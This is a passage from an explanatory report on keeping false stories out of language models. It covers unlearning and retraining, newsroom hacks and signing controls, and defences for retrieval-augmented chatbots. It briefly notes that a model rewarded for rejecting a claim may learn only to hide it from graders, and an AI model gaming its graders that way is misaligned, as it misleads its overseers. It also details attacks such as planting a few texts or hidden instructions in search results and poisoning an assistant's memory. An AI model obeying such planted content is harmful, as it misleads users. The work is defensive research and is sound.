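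**Tracing answers to documents** helps a developer decide what to delete. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMoTrace, released in 2025, searches Olmo's training data for word-for-word matches with an answer and returns them within seconds. It misses reworded and translated copies, and a match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer. *Influence functions* estimate how an answer would change if a particular document were added to the training data. Grosse and colleagues applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters in 2023, but the method required so much computation that they had to narrow down the candidate documents first. Gao and colleagues mention a 2024 method that attaches an identifier to each document during training so that developers can trace outputs later. None of these methods repairs the model, and a falsehood can return in the next training run if the search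 misses a copy of it.

**Returning to an earlier checkpoint**, a saved copy of the model from partway through training, works if the false text appeared only late in training. Suppose the *Courier*'s story was only in the 100 billion selected tokens that followed Olmo 3's main pretraining. Repeating that stage would take 1.7% as many tokens as the main one, plus new post-training. The saved copy never received the story, so the developer wouldn't need a special test of whether the model had forgotten it. But developers usually shuffle their web pages, which spreads a bad source through the whole run and leaves no clean checkpoint. A developer could hold risky sources back until the end to reduce the training to be repeated, but this would give those sources more influence on the model, because late text has a greater effect.

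**Unlearning** is further training meant to make a model forget something, for example by making the false text less probable. It takes little computing compared with pretraining, but the evidence that it works is poor. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2024) found that existing methods did not remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning, even with a fairly large computing budget. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) reported that retraining "unlearned" models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts restored 88% of the original accuracy on other forgotten facts, so the methods had mostly hidden the information rather than removed it. Hiding a false claim may be enough in a chatbot that only its developer can retrain, but it is weaker protection for a model that anyone can download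 and train further.

**Training on corrections** has better, though indirect, support. Slocum and colleagues' false documents displaced true accounts that the model had learned in pretraining, so true documents should be able to displace a false account. They didn't test this, but their results suggest that corrections should state the true account directly and consistently, in many kinds of document, because variety made a fact affect related tasks. Generating 40,000 documents on one subject cost about $80 with one commercial model and $16 with a cheaper one. Training on them, with an equal number of web pages mixed in, takes less than a hundred-thousandth as many tokens as Olmo 3's pretraining. Generating documents for a thousand claims would cost up to $80,000, which a large developer could easily afford.

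Establishing the truth about a thousand claims is the harder part. Training also has side effects. Models trained on one subject raised it in unrelated conversations, though mixing in web pages and using the masked tag reduced this. Sutradhar and Roger report that models trained on a single false fact became worse at telling real people and places from invented ones. True corrections may do less damage, but a developer should check. A corrected model can also still repeat the falsehood when answering questions the corrections didn't cover, and the next model will learn it again if the developer leaves the original pages in the corpus.

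Developers already post-train their models, and ordinary post-training weakens planted preferences more reliably than it removes triggers. A developer can also reward the model for rejecting a specific claim, but the reward may teach it only to avoid the wording that graders look for. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded a model for not mentioning the tag, and acknowledge that it may have learned to keep quiet about the tag without believing the fact any more than before. Adding an instruction to the system prompt is even quicker and requires almost no resources, but the falsehood can come back whenever the instruction is missing or a user argues with the model.

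### After finding a poisoned source

Taken together, these results suggest an order of work for a developer who learns that a source was hostile after a model has trained on it:

1. Use the lineage records to list every model and dataset that included the source. Then search the corpus for its claims as well as its domain, and count the pages that repeat and contradict each one.
2. Ask each affected model about the claims with web search switched off, in several languages and through indirect tasks. If it doesn't repeat them, clean the corpus for the next model and leave this one alone.
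3. If it does repeat a claim, add a correction to the system prompt the same day, as a stopgap.
4. Check when the text entered training. If it came in a late stage and a clean checkpoint exists, remove the text and its copies and repeat the training from there.
5. If the text was spread through pretraining, train on corrections for the claims that have a well-established true account. Repeat the earlier questions with the system prompt correction removed, and check the model's general abilities.
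6. Retrain from the beginning if corrections fail on a claim that could cause serious harm, or if there is evidence of a backdoor. Corrections can't target a trigger that nobody has found. In other cases, the next scheduled model can start from the cleaned corpus.

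## Keeping false stories out of news wires and publishers' feeds

Newsrooms can stop some false stories before developers have to remove them from a model. Attackers have published false items through real news organisations' channels several times since 2013, and how they got in suggests which controls are worth paying for.

### Poland's false mobilisation order

At 2 p.m. on 31 May 2024, a false dispatch from the state-owned Polish Press Agency (PAP) announced that Poland would call up 200,000 citizens and send them to Ukraine. PAP withdrew it, but it reappeared at 2.20 p.m. and PAP had to withdraw it again, according to the English-language news site Notes from Poland (2024). The first version lasted eight minutes, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian hack leads to false news agency story about Polish mobilization*. The government denied the story at 2.15 p.m., five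 minutes before it reappeared. The dispatch appeared in the agency's news service as well as on its website, according to Polskie Radio's *Cyberattack on Poland's national Press Agency PAP* (2024).

Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said the hackers had infected an employee's device with malware, according to The Record's *Poland to probe Russia-linked cyberattack on state news agency*. He and the prime minister, Donald Tusk, blamed Russia the same day, but PAP reported that prosecutors were investigating an "undetermined person or persons" involved in or acting for foreign intelligence.

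The story was fairly plausible because the foreign minister had said that week that Poland should not rule out sending troops. But Polish journalists quickly recognised it as false, and the damage seems to have been mainly political. The opposition demanded to know how well the state protected its critical infrastructure.

### Qatar's fabricated quotes

A break-in at the Qatar News Agency preceded far greater damage. At 12:13 a.m. on 24 May 2017, hackers published a story with invented quotes in which Qatar's emir appeared to praise Iran, a rival of neighbouring Saudi Arabia, according to Qatar's *Ministry of the Interior Statement on Piracy Crime on Qatar News Agency* (2017). The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, reported investigators' findings that a hacker had scanned the agency's website on 19 April and used a weakness in it to install malicious software on 22 April. The intruder therefore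 had access for about a month before publishing the story.

Qatar announced the hack immediately, according to its Government Communications Office's *Qatar marks one year since QNA hack* (2018), but Saudi and Emirati broadcasters kept reporting the quotes. On 5 June, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain and Egypt cut diplomatic and trade ties with Qatar. Qatar calls the quotes a pretext for the blockade. The four governments had older complaints about Qatar and might have acted anyway, but a prompt correction does little when the audience has reasons to prefer the false version.

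US intelligence officials said that the UAE orchestrated the hack and that senior Emiratis discussed the plan on 23 May, according to The Independent's *UAE hacked Qatari government sites, sparking regional upheaval*. The officials didn't know whether the UAE did the hacking itself or paid someone else. Firstpost reported that the Emirati embassy in Washington denied any role. If the reported dates are right, the malicious software was in place a month before the discussion, so the discussion was probably about using the access rather than gaining it.

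### A tweet and a press release that moved markets

Hackers took over the AP's Twitter account on 23 April 2013 and falsely reported at 1:07 p.m. that two explosions at the White House had injured the president. AP staff disclosed the breach within ten minutes, and Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, briefly lost $136.5 billion in value in a three-minute plunge, according to Reuters data in Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. Programs that trade on headlines probably made the fall steeper. Prices soon recovered, but investors who had sold at the bottom lost money.

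The AP said phishing attempts on its corporate network preceded the fake tweet, according to eWeek's *AP News Service Hacked, Fake Tweet Says White House Attacked*. Phishing messages trick people into giving away their passwords, and Twitter did not yet offer a second log-in step that could have made a stolen password useless. The Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported President Bashar al-Assad, claimed responsibility, according to Los Angeles Times' *Fake AP tweet latest hacking claimed by pro-Assad ‘army’* (2013). It is less clear how closely Assad's government directed the group.

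A forged press release can put a false story on a news wire without anyone hacking a newsroom. On 22 November 2016, someone emailed journalists a release in the name of Vinci, a French construction company, announcing accounting irregularities of €3.5 billion and the dismissal of the finance director. Bloomberg published headlines from it almost at once, and Vinci's shares fell by 18%. The company denied the story within minutes, and the shares regained most of the loss. The release gave a false phone number for Vinci's press office and came with an imitation of the company's website, so a reporter who used those details to check the story would have reached the forger.

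France's market regulator fined Bloomberg €5 million in 2019 for publishing information from a press release that it should have known was false, and an appeal court later reduced the fine to €3 million. Nobody has publicly established who sent the release or whether anyone foreign was involved.

### Ghostwriter's replaced articles

Mandiant, a security company, used the name Ghostwriter for a series of operations that had targeted Lithuania, Latvia and Poland since at least March 2017, mostly with stories hostile to NATO. The hackers broke into news sites' publishing systems and replaced existing content with fabricated articles. In September 2019, for example, a news site in the Lithuanian city of Kaunas carried a false report that German soldiers had desecrated a Jewish cemetery there, according to LRT (2020), Lithuania's public broadcaster. A fabricated article that replaces an old one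 may go unnoticed longer than a newly added one, because it can keep the old address and date and needn't appear on the homepage.

SC Magazine reported that the operators also emailed fabricated stories to news organisations and officials. In an update, Mandiant described more than twenty further incidents, including five between October 2020 and January 2021 that used hijacked social media accounts of Polish officials. A reporter who checked a story against one of those accounts could have found the false story confirmed there. The campaign involved so many sites that a single correction time or measure of damage would mean little.

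Mandiant first assessed with moderate confidence that the campaign was "aligned with Russian security interests". It later held the government of Belarus at least partly responsible, according to CyberScoop's *Mandiant links Belarus to Ghostwriter campaign*. The two assessments are compatible, since Belarus is Russia's ally. The second took years of investigation, which is a reason for caution when officials name a culprit within hours.

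### Four break-ins in November 2026

At 1 a.m. on 4 November 2026, readers of the *Kyiv Independent*, an English-language newspaper, received an email from its newsletter service stating that President Zelensky had launched a nuclear warhead at Kyiv. The hackers also had access to the content management system, the software journalists use to write and publish, according to the Kyiv Independent (2026). Staff began working on the breach that night, but the hackers sent three more emails from 2:30 p.m. that day and posted similar messages on the website. Staff deleted the posts immediately. It was evidently much easier to notice false items than to shut out the hackers, who still had access after 13 hours.

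The newspaper suspects Russia because of what the messages contained, but Antoniuk (2026) notes in *Ukrainian news outlet Kyiv Independent hit by suspected Russian cyberattack* that the newspaper gave no technical evidence.

Two days later, hackers used the newsletter account of another Ukrainian outlet, Ukrainska Pravda (unrelated to the Pravda network), to report a terrorist attack in Kyiv that hadn't happened. On 11 November, hackers took over the homepage and X account of Ukraine's state news agency, Ukrinform (Moroziuk, 2026, *Hackers target Ukraine's state news agency Ukrinform, replace website with anti-Ukrainian messages*). They posted slogans and a crossed-out flag, which no reader would mistake for news, but the same access might have let them publish a believable false story.

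The last of the four matters most to AI companies that license news. After detecting an intruder, AFP took its AFP Forum platform offline on 26 November. Customers use the platform to browse and download AFP's stories, photographs and videos. Antoniuk (2026), in *Cyberattack disrupts global news distribution platform at France’s AFP*, reports that the attacker is unknown and that it's unclear whether other AFP systems were affected. Nobody has reported a planted story. But someone who could edit files on such a platform could change a story after AFP's editors had finished with it, and they might not notice.

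### Controls at the moment of release

No single control would have stopped all these attacks:

| Case | Log-in that resists phishing | Approval by a second person | Call to a known number |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP tweet | Probably, had Twitter offered one | No, since the password gave direct access to the account | No |
| Vinci release | No | Only if the second person checked the source | Yes |
| Qatar News Agency | No, the way in was a software weakness | Only if a separate system enforced it | No |
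| Polish dispatch | Not if the malware used a session already open | Probably, if the approval came from another device | No |

A log-in code sent by text message stops an attacker who has only the password, but a convincing fake log-in page can capture the code too. Passkeys and hardware security keys resist this because they work only at the genuine site's address. They don't help once malware is running on a computer where an employee has already logged in. A publishing system can reduce that risk by requiring confirmation before each urgent release and by accepting connections only from devices that the agency manages.

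**Two-person release.** An urgent item goes out only after a second editor approves it from their own account and device. The system that sends stories to customers should enforce this rule, because an intruder who controls the content management system could switch off a rule that exists only there. Agencies compete on speed, and a second check might add ten or twenty seconds, so they could limit it to items that would do the most damage if false, such as military orders, attacks, deaths of leaders and bank failures. Editors may start approving everything by habit, so the second editor needs to see where the story came from as well as its text.

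**Call-back verification.** Before publishing a surprising press release, a reporter calls the organisation on a number from the newsroom's own records. Reporters can collect the numbers of large companies and ministries in advance. They can use the same check for a sensational post from an official's account, since the Ghostwriter campaign hijacked several such accounts.

Newsletter services, social media accounts and customer feeds each have their own passwords or access keys. If the content management system stores all of them, one break-in there gives hackers access to every channel. Storing the keys separately reduces that risk and leaves the newsroom a channel for denying the false story. Hackers reached two channels at each of the *Kyiv Independent*, Ukrinform and the Qatar News Agency, though it isn't known whether stored keys were the reason.

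**Monitoring.** A separate program can read the website and feeds as a customer would and compare every item with the editors' record of what they released. An item with no draft, author or approval should trigger an alarm within seconds. The program also has to recheck old pages to catch replaced articles. Monitoring the server for new or altered program files might have revealed the malicious software in Qatar during the month it was inactive.

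These controls cost little compared with an agency's other expenses, but a local site such as the one in Kaunas may have no technical staff. Such a site will usually do better using a hosting company that applies updates and enforces strong log-ins than running its own server.

### Corrections that machines can obey

Deleting a false item from the agency's website doesn't delete the copies that customers have already downloaded. Newsrooms traditionally send a "kill" notice to tell editors not to use a story, but a program that loads stories into a chatbot's search index may add the notice as another story.

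The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), the news industry's standards body, has formats that avoid this problem. In NewsML-G2 and the simpler ninjs, every item has a permanent identifier, a version number and a publication status. To withdraw a story, the agency sends the same identifier with a higher version number and the status "canceled". The customer's software finds the old version, removes it from display and stops using it. The agency can use the status "withheld" to do the same temporarily while editors investigate.

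Ordinary publishers' feeds are less capable of withdrawing or correcting a story. RSS, the most common format, has no standard way to tell subscribers to delete an item, so an item removed from the feed may stay in a subscriber's database indefinitely. Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing web pages to software, has a field for corrections that a publisher can fill in when it amends an article at the same address, but a search tool has to revisit the page to find the correction.

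A machine-readable notice also gives attackers a new target. An intruder who can cancel stories could withdraw an accurate report on Halvik's water from every customer at once. Requiring two people to approve each cancellation would slow the response to a real emergency. A reasonable compromise is to let one editor withhold an item immediately and require a second to confirm the cancellation or restore the item within, say, 15 minutes.

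Customers must also act on the notices, and licensing contracts could require them to do so within a fixed time. An AI company that keeps its own copies should remove the item from its search index, from stored answers that used it and from any collection set aside for training. The Polish dispatch was online for only eight minutes the first time, but a program that checks the wire every five minutes would have collected it. Holding urgent stories for 15 minutes unless a second agency confirms them would have given such a program time to receive the cancellation, but it could also slow answers about real emergencies.

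A newsroom should expect to lose its usual channel for corrections. When hackers sent nuclear warnings through Ukraine's air raid app on 1 November 2026, the government directed residents to the military's social media channels (Cook, 2026, *Ukraine and Russia hit by hoax nuclear threat alerts after cyberattacks*). Ukrinform announced its own breach on Telegram. A customer's software can use a backup channel only if the customer has recorded that channel's address beforehand.

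### How content credentials work

Content credentials, the signed records attached to media files, follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Sony and the BBC. For a news photograph, signing works like this:

1. The camera or editing program writes a set of statements about the picture, such as when and with what device the photographer took it, and what edits followed.
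2. It computes a hash of the image data, leaving out the space where the credentials themselves will go, and adds that hash to the statements.
3. It hashes each statement and puts the hashes into one short record, the *claim*.
4. It signs the claim with a private key and attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the key's holder. An independent service can add a signed time.
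5. It stores everything in the file as a *manifest*.

If an editor then crops the picture in a compatible program, the program adds a new manifest and keeps the earlier one as an "ingredient", so a reader can see both the photographer's signature and the editor's.

To check an image, the reader's software hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the manifest. It does the same for the statements, then uses the public key in the certificate to verify the signature. Finally, it checks that the certificate comes from an authority on a list it trusts and was valid and unrevoked at the time of signing.

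A picture can pass all these checks and still mislead, for example if it shows a staged scene or has a false caption. The certificate may also identify only the maker of the camera or software, so a reader can't use it to check whether a picture came from the BBC.

### Lists of verified publishers

The IPTC therefore maintains the Origin Verified News Publishers List, which links certificates to news organisations. The IPTC confirms that each applicant is the organisation it claims to be. The BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada were among the first to join. The *Halvik Courier* could create its own certificate and sign its stories, but software that relied on the list would not show them as coming from a verified publisher.

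The list is about identity and doesn't rate accuracy. RSF's Journalism Trust Initiative comes closer by having auditors check whether an outlet follows published standards on matters such as ownership, corrections and editorial independence, though they audit procedures rather than individual stories. Another scheme, trust.txt, is a text file on a publisher's website that lists the other sites and social media accounts the publisher controls and the associations it belongs to. A program can compare this file with the associations' own files. Someone who hijacks the website can edit its file but can't easily edit an association's as well.

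Verified lists would be most useful against impersonation. Russian operations published at least 906 fake reports under the names of 163 real outlets between March 2023 and September 2026, according to NewsGuard figures in Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026). The fakes copy logos, graphics and sometimes a reporter's voice, much as Doppelgänger's sites copy whole newspapers. This requires no hacking. The forgers could not produce Euronews' signature, for example, but a missing signature looks suspicious only if Euronews signs all its real videos and viewers' apps check for it.

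### Cameras sign, platforms strip

Camera makers have adopted credentials faster than the platforms where people see pictures. Leica sold the first camera with built-in credentials in 2023, and Sony and Nikon followed with models aimed at news photographers. The AP tested Sony's system in the field before its general release. Google's Pixel 10 phone, released in 2025, attaches credentials to every photograph its camera app takes, so the technology is no longer limited to professionals.

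Most of these credentials are lost before they reach the reader, because websites and messaging apps usually shrink or re-encode pictures and discard the attached data, often to save space. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any indication that the video wasn't real, and they had to open the description to see it. A California law passed that month will forbid large platforms from knowingly stripping such data, starting in January 2027.

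An invisible watermark can partly solve the problem. The publisher hides an identifier in the pixels and keeps the manifest in an online database. The identifier survives moderate resizing and compression, so a reader's software can extract it and look up the manifest. AFP tested this combination with Nikon cameras during the 2024 US election. A watermark is weaker evidence than a hash because it is designed to tolerate small changes, and an attacker might copy it onto another picture. The software should also compare the picture with the stored original.

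### Plain text

Credentials offer much less protection to text, which makes up most of what wires carry and language models learn from. A photograph's file can hold a manifest, but copying a paragraph from a web page loses the page's metadata. The C2PA has a method for hiding a manifest in the text itself as invisible characters, but many programs delete unusual characters when they clean text, and a developer preparing training data would probably do so too.

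An agency can instead sign each story separately and send the signature alongside it in the feed. This works well between an agency and its direct customers, who can check the exact words they receive. It would help in a case like the AFP break-in. If AFP signed stories in its editorial system and kept the signing key off the delivery platform, an intruder on that platform could alter a story but not re-sign it, and customers' software would reject the altered version.

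Newspapers shorten agency copy and write their own headlines, but changing even one comma breaks the signature that protects the story. They could keep the original and its signature as an ingredient of the edited version, as photo editors do, but few text-editing tools support this. Web crawlers then collect the newspaper's version, which has no link to the agency that a program could check. An AI company that licenses a wire directly can avoid this loss by verifying every story's signature on arrival and storing the result in its lineage records before extracting the plain text.

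### Would signing have stopped the Polish dispatch?

If PAP had signed every dispatch in 2024 and its customers' software had rejected anything unsigned, the outcome would have depended on when the agency signed each dispatch. This assumes that the intruder worked through an employee's infected computer, as Gawkowski's account suggests.

The cheapest design signs each story automatically when an employee presses "publish". Under that design, the false mobilisation story would have gone out with a valid PAP signature, because the publishing system couldn't distinguish the intruder from an employee. Signing would have made things slightly worse, since customers who trusted the signature might have been slower to doubt the story.

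In a stricter design, each journalist signs with a key stored on a small hardware device and must touch the device for each dispatch. Malware could not copy the key or supply the touch. It might still swap the text just as the journalist was about to sign a routine item, since an ordinary security key has no screen to show the story. The touch requirement would have given the intruder less control over the timing, and a second release at 2.20 p.m. would have needed another touch from a journalist who by then had every reason to be suspicious.

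A third design would probably have stopped both releases. The signing service would sit outside the publishing system and sign an urgent item only after a second editor had read and approved it on a different device. The intruder would have had to compromise that device too, or fool the editor into approving a general mobilisation that no government office had announced. Most of the protection comes from the second editor's review. The signature lets customers check that the item was approved, provided the agency never uses the same key for anything unapproved.

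All three designs fail if PAP's website publishes unsigned text, because people and crawlers would have read the false order there. Few browsers or crawlers check signatures on news text, so the website needs the approval rule too.

The second release also shows why a newsroom must be able to revoke keys quickly. About 12 minutes passed between the first withdrawal and the story's reappearance. If PAP had identified and revoked the compromised account's key in that time, customers' software would have refused the second dispatch. But revoking a key shared by the whole agency would also have blocked genuine news, including the denial. An agency can avoid this by giving each desk its own key and keeping a reserve key offline for corrections.

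Revocation also has to specify when the key stopped being trustworthy. If an intruder gained access at noon, that morning's dispatches are still genuine, and customers need independently signed timestamps to tell them from later forgeries. Without these timestamps, an intruder who copied the key could backdate a forgery to the previous day. Keeping the key in hardware that never releases it prevents copying, but an intruder can still misuse the key while they have access to the system.

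A camera can sign a false image even if nobody has stolen its key. In September 2025, a photographer found a way to make a Nikon Z6III sign a picture it hadn't taken, by using its multiple-exposure mode to combine an unsigned image with a new shot. Nikon suspended its credential service and revoked the certificates it had issued, which also affected photographers who had used the service honestly.

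## Protecting the search results that chatbots read

A false story can reach chatbots even if a news agency secures its own wire, because many chatbots also search the open web. Search is the quickest route for an attacker and the easiest to close, because a planted page works "without touching the model at all" (Miller, 2026, *AI Manipulation*), so neither the attacker nor the search company has to wait for another round of training.

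### Five places to intervene

A chatbot's search has five stages, and each offers a different control:

| Stage | How a planted claim gets through | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Query: the chatbot turns the question into search terms | The terms repeat a leading question, or the search covers only one language | Search in neutral words and in several languages |
| Index: the search engine looks through its stored pages | The index includes the hostile site | Exclude known sites and obey withdrawal notices |
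| Ranking: software picks the best matches | The page closely matches the question | Give weight to the source's record as well as relevance |
| Reading: the model reads the chosen pages | Copies look like agreement | Read pages separately and count origins |
| Answer: the model writes its reply | The reply presents the claim as fact | Name the source, warn the user or decline to answer |

The language of a search can greatly affect which sources a chatbot finds, but the query stage gets little attention. In *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies asked four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English answers and 4.0% of Latvian answers. A chatbot that also searched in Latvian when a user asked in Russian would have had more independent reporting to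 read.

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of defences, adds a stage it calls traceback, which comes after the chatbot has answered. If the company records which pages the chatbot read for each answer, engineers can find the page behind a false answer and remove it.

### Five planted texts among 2.7 million

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) was an early demonstration of how little text an attacker needs. The researchers chose a wrong answer for each test question and added five texts supporting it to a database of 2,681,468 genuine texts. The model gave the chosen wrong answer to 97% of the questions. The researchers also tested paraphrasing and a perplexity filter as defences, but neither was adequate.

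The five texts made up about 0.0002% of the database, but the model reads only the few texts that the search selects. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) notes that the method works only when the planted texts among those results outnumber the ones with the correct answer. Hostile pages can therefore be very rare on the web and still control the answer to a particular question.

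### Reading pages separately

If a model reads all the results together, one bad page can affect how it uses the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to prevent this. The results are split into small groups and the model answers from each group separately, so a planted page can spoil only its own group's answer. In one version, software extracts keywords from each answer and keeps those that appear in many answers. The model then writes its final answer from these keywords alone.

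This cut the success rate of attacks from over 90% to about 10%, mostly in tests with one planted passage among ten. Xiang and colleagues also proved that, for 38% of the questions in a set about recent news, the answer would stay correct no matter what a limited number of planted passages contained.

But reducing answers to keywords loses information. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each page separately. It then uses a second model to find pairs of answers that contradict each other. Software keeps the largest set of pages whose answers do not conflict, and breaks ties in favor of pages ranked higher in the search results. The first model writes its final answer from the full text of those pages. With ten pages, this takes up to 45 comparisons and 11 calls to the first model instead of one.

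Shen and colleagues compared the methods on general-knowledge questions. These are the percentages of correct answers from GPT-4o-mini with ten pages, one of which the attacker controlled:

| Method | No attack | Attack on the top page | Attack on the tenth page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all pages together | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| Combine keywords from separate answers | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
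| Keep the largest consistent set | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

The attack in this table placed hidden instructions to the model in the page rather than publishing a false story, but the paper reports similar trends for false statements.

A model can also compare the pages with what it learned in training. *RAGSentinel* (2026) describes one such method, AstuteRAG, which prompts the model for relevant information from its training, then looks for agreement and conflict with the pages. In Shen and colleagues' tests of this method, an attack on the top page lowered GPT-4o-mini's score only from 59.0% to 58.0%, but lowered a small Llama model's from 62.2% to 9.0%. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models switched from a correct answer to a false one more often when told to put documents first than when allowed to rely on prior knowledge. But prior knowledge doesn't help with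 events after the model's training.

All the methods that look for agreement among pages need accurate pages to outnumber planted ones. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this, and the mathematical guarantee in *ReliabilityRAG* assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the results. The default test in *PRA-RAG* (2026), a later defence, uses only one planted text among eight results (20%, rounded down).

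The two teams disagree about whether the search ranking can help. Shen and colleagues argue that a high position is hard to win because search engines have spent two decades fighting manipulation. Xiang and colleagues don't rely on rankings because attackers can manipulate them. Shen and colleagues have a good case when the subject is popular, but reaching the top takes much less effort when hardly anyone has written about the subject.

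### Counting origins instead of pages

Suppose a user asks whether Halvik's water is contaminated, and the search returns ten pages. Seven carry the *Courier*'s story: the *Courier* itself, three sister sites, two aggregators and a regional newspaper that quoted it. The other three report that the water is clean, each based on separate tests: the water company's, a university's and a resident's.

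Seven pages carry the false story and three carry the accurate account, so counting pages favors the false story. Keeping the largest consistent set would be even worse, because the seven copies agree with each other and the software would discard the three accurate pages before the model wrote its answer. Counting independent origins favors the accurate account three to one, because the seven copies share a single origin.

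Journalists already count copies of a report as one source, but models often don't. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed models false claims about invented people, which no model could check from memory. Phi4, a small model, accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. Llama 3.2's acceptance rate rose from 6% to 71%. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% after a single report, which left little room for copies to raise the rate.

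Disclosing the copying did not work reliably. A note that all three reports were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference to phi4 or Llama 3.2. The note did affect Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it then accepted none of the claims, including the true ones.

It worked better to remove the copies before the model saw them. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into real news articles and used software to keep only the earliest report from each group of copies. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell:

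- from 57% to 9% when the other reports were word-for-word copies
- from 67% to 14% when a language model had reworded them
- from 67% to 34% when it had also added invented details

The improvement for word-for-word copies is partly circular, because the researchers had used the same software to find those copies. Removing copies also lowered the share of true claims that phi4 accepted by 2.4 percentage points, and the share that Llama 3.2 accepted by about 10 points, because repetition had made the models more likely to accept true claims too. The experiment was about which news a model should learn from, but developers of search tools face the same choice.

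The software detects reworded copies by comparing names, dates, figures and quotations. If fewer than 40% of those in an article are new compared with an earlier one, it treats the later article as a copy. This caught 91% of phi4's rewrites but only 17% of articles that outlets had based on the same agency story or press release, because journalists usually add names and figures of their own. The software could therefore count the regional newspaper's version of the Halvik story as a second origin. Metales and colleagues suggest also checking agency credits, outlet ownership and the time between reports.

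Some campaigns are designed to defeat checks that only count pages. Miller reports that material from the sanctioned Foundation to Battle Injustice reached chatbots' answers through 437 different links, on sites that reinforced one another.

### Ranking by provenance

A search tool can also favour pages from sources with a good record, but it is hard to decide how much weight to give that record. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, August 2026) found this difficulty with a program that stores an AI assistant's memories. A chatbot that reads a false page may save the claim to memory and repeat it in later conversations, even after the search engine has removed the page.

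Karunanidhi took 120 questions about past conversations and, for each, added three short false exchanges to the assistant's stored text. These made up 1.2% of the text and cut the assistant's accuracy from 85.0% to 30.0%. The program's content screen detected most hidden instructions in a separate test, but it let through all 360 false exchanges, which contained no instructions, only wrong facts in ordinary language.

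The program also ranked memories by a score that combined similarity to the question with trust in the channel they came through:

score = 0.60 × similarity + 0.15 × trust + smaller terms.

Conversations with the user had a trust value of 0.7, and text from outside sources had 0, so a genuine memory gained 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105 points from trust. An outside text could cancel that advantage by being 0.175 more similar to the question (0.105 ÷ 0.60). The false exchanges reused the question's wording and gained 0.32. Accuracy with this setting was 31.7%, statistically indistinguishable from accuracy with no defence.

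Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 for similarity and 0.35 for trust, so that an outside text had to be 0.544 more similar. Accuracy rose to 47.5%. But in a further test, nobody had planted anything and the correct information came from an untrusted channel. Accuracy was 85.8% without the trust weighting and 4.2% with it, because the correct information didn't reach the model for any of the 120 questions. The model usually declined to answer, which is safer than repeating a falsehood but doesn't help someone who needs the information.

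This was one program with one embedding model (the software that measures similarity), so other systems might have a workable setting between the two. Still, a search tool that heavily penalised unknown sites would lose the Halvik resident's water tests in the same way. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of retrieved text from untrusted sources instead of lowering their scores, but hasn't tested this. With a limit of three pages in ten, the *Courier* and its sister sites could not fill the results, and the resident's blog could still appear.

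### When nobody has written the accurate account

Counting origins corrects the Halvik answer only because three accurate reports exist. In a data void there may be none, and the false story then wins by one origin to zero. A stricter rule, requiring two independent origins before the chatbot presents a claim as fact, would make it decline to answer instead:

| What the search finds | Most pages | Most origins | At least two origins |
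|---|---|---|---|
| Seven copies of the false story, three separate accurate reports | False | Accurate | Accurate |
| Seven copies of the false story | False | False | No answer |
| Seven copies and a second invented account | False | False | False |
| One accurate report that nobody else has | Accurate | Accurate | No answer |

The last two rows show the rule's limits. A contractor can defeat it by having someone write a second story from scratch, with different witnesses and figures. The rule also blocks genuine exclusives, including a local newspaper's report on a real leak. In Metales and colleagues' tests with real articles, requiring two apparent origins, with no model judging the claims, let through 1% of copied falsehoods but 99% of falsehoods from two colluding sources. It accepted only half of the true claims, because the researchers had given the other half a single source.

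A model is more likely to decline to answer if the software has removed copies first. When Metales and colleagues allowed phi4 to answer "unsure", it did so for 68% of false claims backed by one report. With three copies of the report, it was unsure about 4% and accepted the rest. A chatbot could also give a partial answer, saying that one website reports contamination, that no other source confirms it, and that the council's test results would settle the matter. This keeps a true exclusive visible but also gives a false story some publicity.

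### The Global Disinformation Index study

The Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit research group, commissioned tests of two chatbots with web search, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026). The questions were about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets had barely covered. One was "Did Russia take control of Volnoye in Ukraine?" Russia's defence ministry had announced the village's capture, but the Global Disinformation Index says it never happened.

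Each model gave 128 answers to questions about false or contested claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of them and Mistral in 71%. But "repeated" includes answers that attributed the claim to Russia and warned that nobody had confirmed it, and here the models differed widely. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60% and Mistral in 20%. As shares of all 128 answers, the study's percentages work out roughly as follows:

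| Type of answer | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Did not repeat the claim | 30% | 29% |
| Repeated it, but flagged or contradicted it | 42% | 14% |
| Repeated it without judging it | 8% | 23% |
| Presented it as true | 20% | 34% |

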